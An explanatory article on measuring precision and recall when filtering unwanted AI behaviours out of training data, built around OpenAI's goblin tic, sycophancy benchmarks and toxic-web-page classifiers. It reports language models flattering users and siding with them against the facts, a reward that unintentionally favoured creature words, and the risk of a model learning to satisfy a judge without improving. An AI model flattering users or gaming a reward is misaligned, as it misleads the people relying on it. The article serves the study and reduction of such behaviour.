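# Precision and recall in filtering unwanted behaviours out of AI training data

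## What it means to filter a behaviour out of training data

Training-data filtering is the removal of selected text from an AI model's training data, in the hope that the model will not learn what that text teaches. Developers use it to keep out dangerous technical knowledge and offensive material, and more recently to get rid of habits, such as reflexive flattery or a fondness for one odd metaphor. Habits are hard to filter because no particular words reliably identify them. The same phrase can be grating or appropriate depending on the answer, so a filter has to separate good uses from bad, and it will get some of them wrong. In April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an account of one such habit, its models' repeated mentions of goblins.

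### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, just after the launch of the model GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff started counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be added to the list. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, and a rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

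A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures rose again, and this time they were concentrated in one of the personalities users could pick for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

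The instructions explained part of that. The rest came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers more than others, and the model shifts towards whatever earns reward. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing those words higher, which nobody had intended.

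A third of the goblins appeared outside Nerdy and were still unexplained. When OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example prompts and responses that show how the model should answer. The model learns the tic from these examples as if it were part of a good answer, with no reward needed. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI classed as further tic words, and frogs, most of which were legitimate. OpenAI reports no run that removed only those SFT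 examples, so how much of the spread went through them is unknown.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For future models, it also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data. It has described the filter in two ways. In its April account, OpenAI said it filtered data "containing creature-words", which sounds like a plain word match. In a post on X, reproduced in traeai's *Goblin and related magical mentions were overrewarded in training* (2026), it said it filtered data where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts. The first rule would delete a good answer about pigeons nesting on a balcony, while the second would keep it, provided the filter could tell relevant mentions from irrelevant ones.

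It is hard to say whether the filter worked. GPT-5.5 can't be used to test it, because that model's training began before OpenAI had found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, which fits the idea that the tic had got into the SFT data. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the finished model not to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such an instruction can suppress the symptom, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

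OpenAI has since released newer models, beginning with the GPT-5.6 family, introduced in July in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It does not appear to have published a creature count for any of them. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), from August, describes shorter answers and lighter formatting but does not mention goblins. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI concedes that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and suggests a prompt against stock wording such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:". The listed examples include no creatures, which is mildly encouraging but proves very little. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

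A successor model without the goblin habit would not show that filtering worked, because OpenAI changed the reward, the personality and the data at about the same time. Filtering may not have been the cause, since Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that it often had very little effect on the habits they targeted in SFT data.

### The stages of training, and where a filter fits

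Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage has its own corpus, the whole collection of text or examples the model trains on in that stage.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it collected from the web. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, on a far smaller set of prompts and responses. People write some of the responses, but many are generated by a model, called the teacher model, whose behaviours can carry over to the model being trained. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, although its outputs can end up in the SFT data for the next model, as happened with the goblins.

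A filter is any procedure that reads each item in a corpus and flags the ones that seem to show the unwanted behaviour. Deciding what to do with flagged items is a separate step. The simplest choice is to delete them, which we assume for now. A keyword filter flags text that contains words or patterns from a list, called a blocklist. A classifier is a trained model that scores each item by how likely it is to show the behaviour.

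Reinforcement learning leaves little text to filter beforehand, because the model writes it during training. Developers can change the reward instead, as OpenAI did. If they save the outputs and reuse them for training, they can filter them first.

How well a filter works also depends on the training stage. Goblins in a pretraining corpus appear mostly in fairy tales and game manuals, where they belong. In a set of model-written answers about spreadsheets and tax, a goblin is much more likely to be the tic. The same blocklist would therefore make many more mistakes on the pretraining corpus.

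### Four outcomes

A case is an item that actually shows the unwanted behaviour under the developer's definition. A filter can flag a case, miss a case, flag an acceptable item by mistake, or correctly leave an acceptable item alone.

Suppose an SFT corpus holds 10,000 responses, and 200 of them contain a gratuitous creature. The numbers are invented, but the shape is typical.

| | Filter flags it | Filter leaves it | Total |
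|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Case | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

All the standard measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of the corpus that consists of cases: 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of all cases that the filter flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are cases: 160 out of 356, or about 45%.
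- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the filter flags by mistake: 196 out of 9,800, or 2%.

The last two are easy to confuse, and they leave very different impressions. A false-positive rate of 2% sounds like a careful filter. A precision of 45% means that more than half of what it deletes is good text. Both figures describe the same 196 responses. The first divides them among the acceptable items, of which there are thousands, while precision sets them against the few cases that the filter caught. (If cases were rarer, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a lower precision still.)

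OpenAI published no such table for its creature filter, but it remarked that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If so, a filter that flagged every "frog" would have had a precision below 50% on that word.

### Why more recall usually means less precision

A classifier gives each item a score. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the filter flags every item that scores above it.

Suppose the table above comes from a threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer lowers it to 0.4 to catch some of the 40 missed cases. The filter still flags everything it flagged before, plus everything that scored between 0.4 and 0.7. If that band contains 30 cases and 588 good responses, recall rises from 80% to 95%, but precision drops from 45% to about 20%, because the filter now flags 974 responses to catch 190 cases.

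Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, because every item already flagged stays flagged. The new precision is the average of the old precision and the share of cases among the newly flagged items, weighted by the number of items in each group. Precision therefore falls whenever the newly flagged items contain a smaller share of cases than the items already flagged. We should expect this with a good score, because it ranks the likeliest cases highest, so lowering the threshold adds less likely ones.

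Lowering a filter's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, but there are exceptions. If the highest scores go to passages from fantasy stories, which mention goblins often but are entirely acceptable, and the real tics score a little lower, then lowering the threshold to reach the tics would raise both recall and precision. A better filter can also improve both at once, since the trade-off applies only to moving the threshold of a single filter.

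A simple keyword filter has no score to adjust, but changing its blocklist has a similar effect. A list with only "goblin" and "gremlin" misses gratuitous mentions of raccoons. Adding "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" catches more cases but also removes some legitimate mentions of pigeons. Adding "frog" would catch a few gratuitous mentions but remove a larger number of legitimate ones. At some point, adding another word is not worthwhile, and that point depends on how harmful it is to miss a case compared with losing a good example.

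### Knowledge, offensive content and behaviour

The discussion so far has been about removing a tic. Much filtering has had other targets, and results for one target do not fully apply to another.

Filtering out knowledge is meant to produce a model that lacks certain information, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The test for removing a document is whether it contains that information. A laboratory protocol has the same steps in a journal article as in a forum post, whatever the writer's purpose. Some borderline cases are hard (basic virology is useful to nearly everyone), but they concern how much of a subject to remove, and a reader can mostly settle them from the document alone.

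Whether material such as a slur or an explicit image is offensive depends partly on its context. A slur can be abuse in one document and evidence in a court judgment in another. Still, a reader can often recognise offensive content from the item itself.

Removing such content can have side effects even when the filter makes no mistakes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes one in an image generator. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data tended to generate more men than women, while the model trained on filtered data generated almost only men. Part of OpenAI's hypothesis was that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, so a filter against sexual images would remove more images of women. If so, every flag could have been correct and the remaining data would still have been skewed, without any of the four measures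 showing it.

Behaviour is what a model tends to do across subjects, such as which comparisons it uses or how readily it agrees. Of the things a filter might target, behaviour is the hardest to identify from the text of a response alone. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and that need depends on the prompt. The same words of reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something painful and be padding in an answer about file formats. Even a very good filter cannot tell these cases apart if it reads responses without their prompts.

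The same review proposes two measures that show the gap. $I$ is the share of responses in which a pattern occurs, which a word match can detect. $U$ is the share in which the pattern occurs and a human annotator judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. If a keyword filter flags every response that contains the pattern, and the cases it should catch are the unwarranted uses, then its precision on that pattern is exactly $U/I$. This ratio was evidently low for "frog" in OpenAI's data and presumably much higher for "goblin", although OpenAI gives no number.

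Repetition complicates filtering out the goblins more than it does the other two targets. For a developer who wants a model not to know how to culture a pathogen, even one explanation is too much. But OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and that the trouble came from seeing it again and again. A filter that reads one item at a time can't detect that repetition. To catch it, a filter has to count some individually harmless responses as cases because of how many others resemble them, and a developer could reasonably decide to thin such responses out instead of deleting them all.

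## Deciding what counts as a case when context matters

Before a developer can remove gratuitous mentions of goblins, somebody has to decide what makes a mention gratuitous. Precision and recall are both calculated from counts of cases, so two people who define a case differently will get different numbers from the same filter. Epidemiologists have this problem with diseases, and they deal with it by writing a case definition, a rule for what counts as a case, before they start counting.

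### How epidemiologists define a case

CDC's *Lesson 1*, a training text from the US public-health agency, describes a case definition as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has a particular condition. The main benefit is that case counts can be compared. If two counties use the same definition and one reports more listeriosis, the difference is probably real.

A case definition can have grades, as the 1996 US definition of measles did. Any fever with a rash counted as a suspected case. A probable case had a rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or conjunctivitis, but no useful laboratory result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case had either a positive laboratory test, or the same symptoms and a link to another confirmed case.

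Some case definitions are deliberately broad. A suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which covers nearly everyone with rubella, along with people who have measles, chickenpox or a drug allergy. CDC explains that health officials want this breadth for rare and dangerous diseases such as plague, where missing a case could be disastrous. Investigators tracing the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak prefer a narrow definition that includes only people with a confirmed infection, because including people whose diarrhoea had another cause would make the source harder to find.

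When a definition is used to pick people out, a broad one favours recall and a narrow one favours precision. Epidemiologists call recall "sensitivity". They also use "specificity", the share of non-cases that a rule correctly leaves out (100% minus the false-positive rate). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/945* (2018) describes its lowest grade, the possible case, as high in sensitivity and low in specificity.

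A laboratory can check a definition of rubella by testing for the virus, but there is no equivalent test for a verbal habit. The closest medical parallel may be Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness with no known cause and no distinctive laboratory finding. Doctors diagnose it from a fever of at least five days, four of five listed physical signs, and the absence of a more reasonable explanation. The last criterion requires judgement, and a definition of a verbal habit will need a similar one.

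### A definition for one habit

Take an assistant that keeps telling users their feelings are valid. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, measured a wider version of this, which they call emotional validation: reassurance and empathy without critique. On questions asking for personal advice, eight language models did it in 76% of responses on average, against 22% for human answers. Some of that reassurance was surely welcome. A developer who wants to remove only the rest could start with a definition like this one, invented for illustration:

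> A grader judges one assistant response after reading the conversation before it. The response is a case if the assistant, speaking for itself, tells the user that a feeling is valid (or justified, or completely understandable), and at least one of these is also true: the user never expressed that feeling, the reassurance replaces an answer the user asked for, or the reassurance endorses a belief that the facts do not support.

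Borderline examples do much of the work in a definition, because labellers can compare new items with them.

| Response | Case? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels guilty about being relieved that a parent's long illness is over. The assistant calls the relief common and valid. | No | The user raised the feeling and wanted to talk about it. |
| A user asks how to convert a file. The assistant says that feeling overwhelmed by file formats is valid. | Yes | The user never mentioned feeling overwhelmed. |
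| A user suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant calls the anger valid and agrees about the motive. | Yes | The facts do not support the belief. |
| A user asks for a scene in which a therapist comforts a client. The therapist says the line. | No | A fictional character is speaking. |
| A user asks why people find the phrase irritating. The assistant quotes it. | No | The assistant is discussing the phrase. |
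| A user asks for a text message to a friend. The draft tells the friend that their feelings are valid. | Unclear | The message speaks for the user, but the assistant chose the words. |

The deadline example comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or flattery. Under its rules, an assistant should acknowledge the user's frustration, but it fails if it calls the delay deliberate or describes a merely frustrated user as "traumatized". The text-message example has no obvious answer, so whoever writes the definition has to choose one, or different labellers will choose for themselves.

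The unit here is a response, but a developer could choose another. A whole document is a natural unit for web pages, although one soothing sentence might then cause a long and useful article to be removed. Judging single sentences would let the developer cut the phrase and keep the rest of the answer. Judging tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes as single pieces, would allow even finer cuts. Whichever unit the developer chooses, the labeller has to read the whole conversation. Even a full response can be too small a unit. In the ten-turn conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, often once the user had pushed back.

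Cases can be graded as suspected, probable or confirmed fairly easily. A suspected case could be any response with "valid" near a word for a feeling, which a keyword search can find. It becomes probable when one labeller, or a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge, reads the conversation and decides that it meets the definition. It becomes confirmed when two people independently decide that it does.

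### Quotation and fiction

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could tell use from mention in posts that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to rebut it. GPT-4, now a very old model, mistook mention for use in 20% of rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of rebuttals of misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors.

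Classifiers can also miss messages that use a slur. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simpler word-based classifiers on misogynistic slurs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and masked the slur so that the classifiers could use only the surrounding words. The best classifier flagged none of the 72 messages that condemned a slur but missed 14 of the 72 that used one.

The exemption for fiction is harder to defend than the one for quotation. A labeller can see that a character is talking, but a model trained on thousands of scenes with soothing therapists might pick up the phrase anyway. A case definition settles whether a response is objectionable to read, but not whether it teaches a model the habit.

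### One filter, two precisions

An experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues shows how much the choice of definition can matter. They had a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts warranted and the other sided with the user. They ran all 100 replies through Cheng and colleagues' emotional-validation scorer, a model judge that checks for any acknowledgement of the user's feelings. It flagged all 50 replies with the warranted conclusion and 48 of those that sided with the user.

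Suppose a developer used that scorer as a filter. Its precision would depend on what the developer wanted to remove:

| Definition of a case | Cases | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any validation of the user's feelings | 100 | 98 | 98 | 100% | 98% |
| Only unwarranted agreement with the user | 50 | 98 | 48 | 49% | 96% |

Both definitions are reasonable, and the filter flags the same replies under each. (If only one reply in ten were flattering, instead of half, precision under the second definition would drop to about 10%.)

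The broad definition gives the higher precision in the table, whereas the broad definition of rubella gave a lower one, because the two definitions are used differently. The rubella definition is used to select people, and a laboratory test then shows which of them have the disease. In the table, the scorer flags replies and the definition is the standard for judging whether each flag is correct, so a broader definition makes more of the flags correct.

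A judge designed for the narrower definition has higher precision on it but lower recall. In a second test on the same 50 prompts, Luna wrote five correct replies to each in different styles, plus one flattering reply. The judge that Pulipaka and colleagues built flagged 41 of the 50 flattering replies and 18 of the 250 correct ones, for a precision of 69%. The emotional-validation scorer flagged all 50 flattering replies but also 107 correct ones, for a precision of 32%. These figures assume that Luna followed its instructions about which replies should be correct. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a training filter, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules without improving.

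### Pages about harm and pages that cause it

The same choice arises with web pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three categories. Toxic pages promote harm or give instructions for it, as a pro-anorexia community does. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject neutrally or helpfully, like a history of riots or a clinical guide to eating disorders. Everything else is Safe. The categories apply separately to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. A labeller can be quite certain that a page is Topical, so the category does not express doubt as a grade like "suspected" does.

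In C4, a widely used web corpus, an estimated 2.1% of pages are Toxic and 6.8% fall in the middle category, Topical. If a developer wanted to remove only the Toxic pages, a filter that caught every page on a harmful subject, and nothing else, would have a precision of about 24%.

To build a test set, Mendu and colleagues took a million random pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and used a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. They sampled from these across topics and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

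They then wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4 Omni, which they call TTP. Measured against the experts' labels, it identified Toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. It did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. They attribute the lower scores to pages that report someone's hateful words without endorsing them, which is the use-mention problem again, this time in whole web pages.

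HarmFormer is Mendu and colleagues' smaller classifier for filtering at scale. It has 149 million parameters, reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and was trained on about 253,000 pages labelled by TTP. Its reported precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 are slightly better than TTP's own figures. However, TTP also labelled the test pages, so these scores measure agreement with TTP, not with the experts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that an imperfect reference can make a medical test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. HarmFormer probably shares some of TTP's errors because it was trained on TTP's labels. Most of its false positives were also reporting pages, a problem that Mendu and colleagues trace partly to the prompt.

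HarmFormer had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84 on a separate set of sentences that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools. Those sentences are much shorter than web pages and were labelled using a different definition, so the lower precision can't simply replace the 0.88. Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered pages, so they did not measure how such a filter would affect a model's behaviour.

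### What labellers can agree on

A developer can test a definition by double labelling, in which two people apply it to the same items without conferring. Suppose Ana and Ben label 200 responses:

| | Ben: case | Ben: not a case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana: case | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ana: not a case | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 170 responses, or 85%. That sounds good, but most responses aren't cases, and two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

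$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Ana labels 20% of the responses as cases and Ben labels 25%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on $0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.65$ of the responses. Kappa is therefore $0.20 / 0.35$, or about 0.57.

Real projects get similar figures. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports agreement of 0.57 between two people who checked fine-tuning examples flagged for removal. Cheng and colleagues reached at least 0.63 on a version of kappa for three or more labellers, after a pilot round in which the labellers discussed their disagreements. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial", which is rather generous because labellers can still disagree on many items.

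Disagreement between labellers limits what anyone can learn about a filter. If a filter flags exactly the 40 responses Ana would flag, its precision and recall are both 100% by her labels. By Ben's labels, its precision is 75%, because he would flag only 30 of those 40, and its recall is 60%, because he would flag 50 responses in total. Because Ana and Ben disagree, no change to the filter could make it score perfectly by both sets of labels.

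Rare cases make this much worse. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat the majority verdict of a group of experts as the truth and ask how well another expert would score against it. If that expert matches the majority with probability $p$, and a share $m$ of the items are cases, the expected recall is $p$ and the expected precision is

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-m)(1-p)}$$

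Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and 10 of 1,000 items are cases. The expert finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 acceptable items, so precision is 9 out of 108, or 8%. Precision would be 50% if a tenth of the items were cases, and 90% if half were.

Now suppose a perfect filter flags exactly the 10 true cases, and the developer scores it against this one expert's labels. The expert marked 108 items as cases, and the filter caught 9 of them, so its measured recall is 8% even though it missed no true cases. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds a related problem in medicine, where unreliable expert readings make a test's measured sensitivity and specificity too low, and recommends having several experts read the same data.

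These numbers are probably too pessimistic for most corpora, because they are calculated as if people disagreed equally often about every item. Some items are easy to judge, such as a page of tyre sizes, which clearly contains no emotional validation. If experts always agree on 900 of the acceptable items, and the 90% rate applies only to the 10 cases and 90 lookalikes, the expert's expected precision rises from 8% to 50%. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays read by a panel of five radiologists. Other radiologists matched the panel's majority 95% of the time where the panel had agreed, but only 63% where it had split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

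Reading the disputed items often shows how to repair a definition. If most of Ben's 20 extra cases call the user's anger valid and then disagree with the user, for example, the definition needs a sentence about such replies. Ana and Ben should then label a fresh sample, since they have already discussed the old one. Some items will stay unclear, and it helps to let labellers mark them that way. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) gave its three labellers an "ambiguous" option and set aside 73 items without a clear verdict. Excluding such items makes the reference labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than filtering the corpus, where the filter must still handle them.

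High agreement between labellers doesn't prove that a definition is right. Two labellers may agree because they both mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness.

### Narrow or broad?

One argument for a narrow definition is that it spares good text, which for emotional validation includes ordinary kindness. Pulipaka and colleagues had Luna write 200 replies with no sympathy, and the validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of them. Their own judge rated 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. A developer who filtered fine-tuning data with the broad definition would keep cold replies like these and delete many of the kind ones. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't train a model on data filtered this way, so how cold it would become is a guess.

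Narrow definitions are harder to apply, however, because they usually depend on intent or on whether something was warranted. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the cases under the wording criterion but only 33% under the intent criterion. When the criteria for intent and instructions called for different verdicts on the same text, the models often gave the same verdict under both. The reference labels came from another model's scores, and newer models may do better. Still, a model judge may apply a cruder definition than the careful, narrow one a developer wrote.

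A broad definition makes sense when a single missed case could do serious harm, which is why health officials use one for plague. It also suits habits that annoy people mainly through repetition, like the goblins, because a labeller may find nothing wrong with any single instance.

For a habit like this one, the best compromise is probably to label broadly, record the type of each item, and decide later which types to remove. *SITO* (2026), a test set for tools that detect harmful messages, works roughly this way. It counts a message as harmful if a perpetrator wrote it, a victim discloses ongoing harm in it, or a third party reports such harm, presumably because those people need help. A developer filtering training data might want to keep the disclosures and reports. Of the 1,179 harmful messages, 814 come from perpetrators, so a detector that was perfect by *SITO*'s definition would have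 only 69% precision for that developer. *SITO* reports disclosures separately so that readers who would label them differently can recompute the results.

Separate labels also make it easier to change the definition of a case, which happens often. The CDC published its first case definition for SARS in March 2003, modified it two weeks later, and had changed it several more times by June. A developer who has recorded each item's type can recount the cases under a new definition in minutes, but one who has recorded only "case" or "not a case" may have to label everything again.

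## Measuring base rates, precision and recall in a real corpus

Once a developer has a case definition, they can count the cases in the corpus. A filter's precision depends on how common cases are, so a filter with high precision on one corpus can delete mostly good text from another.

### From base rate to precision

The relation comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how likely a cause is once the evidence is in. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. A corpus of $N$ items contains $\pi N$ cases, and the filter flags a share $r$ of them. It also contains $(1-\pi)N$ acceptable items, and the filter flags a share $f$ of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and $N$ cancels:

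$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 0.2% of a million responses contain the unwanted behaviour. That rate is realistic. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives 2 posts in 1,000 as an example of the rates Facebook reports for hate speech. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1,900 of the 2,000 unwanted responses, but also 9,980 of the 998,000 acceptable ones. Its precision is 16%, so about five in every six responses it deletes are acceptable.

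| Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 95% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 0.1% | 1,900 | 998 | 66% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |

A tenfold cut in the false-positive rate does about as much for precision as a tenfold rise in the base rate. Writing the formula in odds shows why:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

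Before the filter runs, the odds that a response is a case are 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by $r/f$, which is 95 here, giving 95 to 499, or roughly 1 to 5. Catching every case would only raise the filter's precision from 16.0% to 16.7%. For most of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to fall below about 0.19%, slightly less than the base rate.

None of this is new mathematics, but people still get it wrong in practice, and they seldom find out. A rare exception comes from finance. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a detector that scanned the price of a stock-index future for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements. Official release calendars gave the dates of the real announcements, so they could check every detection. The same detector had run on three sets of dates:

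| Dates scanned | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Real | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

The detector's measured precision on the third set was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, with the detector's false-positive rate of 36%, gives a prediction of 17.7%. Averaging the precisions on the first two sets would have given a prediction of 95.5%.

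The detector's false-positive rate was 36%, which is terrible. It accepted any two-minute price move more than ten times as large as the typical one-second move. Though this threshold looked strict, it often let ordinary noise through, because random two-minute moves are about eleven times as large as one-second moves. Testing the detector on dates from the Federal Reserve's calendar could not have revealed the mistake, because every date had a real announcement and the detector had no chance to raise a false alarm.

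Huang and colleagues conclude that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one set of items to another, while precision does not. This holds for price noise, which is much the same from one day to the next, but it is less safe to assume for text, because the same blocklist makes more mistakes on fairy tales than on tax advice. The developer therefore needs measurements from the corpus that the filter will screen.

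Precision is the easiest of the three to measure because it only requires labelling a random sample of the flagged items. If the true precision is 16%, 400 labels will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of it. The base rate and recall are harder to measure because both depend on cases that nobody has found yet.

### Estimating the base rate

The simplest method is to label a random sample of the whole corpus. For rare behaviours the sample has to be large. To estimate a base rate $\pi$ to within a relative margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

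$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-\pi)}{\pi\, d^2}$$

labels. For a base rate of 0.2% and a margin of a quarter either way (that is, between 0.15% and 0.25%), $n$ comes to about 30,700. At a minute per response, that is more than 500 hours of reading. Almost all of it goes on responses that are obviously fine, since the sample should contain only about 61 cases, and the number of cases is what determines the margin. At a base rate of 2%, about 3,000 labels would contain the same number of cases and give the same relative margin.

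A filter can make the sampling more efficient even if it isn't accurate enough to delete anything. The developer scores the whole corpus, sorts it into bands by score, and labels a random sample from each band. The estimated base rate is the average of the rates in the bands, with each band weighted by its share of the corpus:

$$\hat\pi = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of the corpus in band $h$ and $\hat p_h$ is the share of cases in the labelled sample from that band.

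Suppose a developer labels 500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring responses in a corpus of a million and finds 75 cases, which implies about 1,500 in that group. The developer then labels 4,000 of the other 990,000 responses and finds 2 cases, which implies another 495. The estimated total is 1,995, or 0.2% of the corpus. The margin of error is about 38% either way, but that figure is rough because the lower-scoring sample contained only two cases. A simple random sample would need around 13,000 labels to match that precision, instead of 4,500.

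With this method, called stratified sampling, people make the final judgement on every sampled item, so a bad scoring model can waste labels but cannot bias the estimate. In simulations on 1.7 million online comments, Wei and colleagues found that a good choice of bands saved up to half the labels, while the worst choices did no better than plain random sampling. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of items and taking a small pilot sample from each band to see where further labels would help most.

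*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain for recall. The task was to find the few paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its conversations with firms. Across 1,000 trials, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and hardly changed their average.

A cheaper idea is to run the filter over everything, count the flags, and correct for its known errors. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged share of the corpus, $q$, consists of correct and wrong flags, so $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for the base rate gives

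$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The filter with the 1% false-positive rate flags 11,880 of the million responses, so $q$ is 1.188%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.188%, and dividing by 0.94 gives the true base rate of 0.2%.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to $f$. If the developer believed that the false-positive rate was 1.1%, the estimate would be 0.09%, less than half the true rate. At 1.2% it would be negative. The developer would know from a negative estimate that one of the inputs was wrong, but could easily mistake 0.09% for a correct answer.

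Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example with the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's recall at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data barely constrain it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

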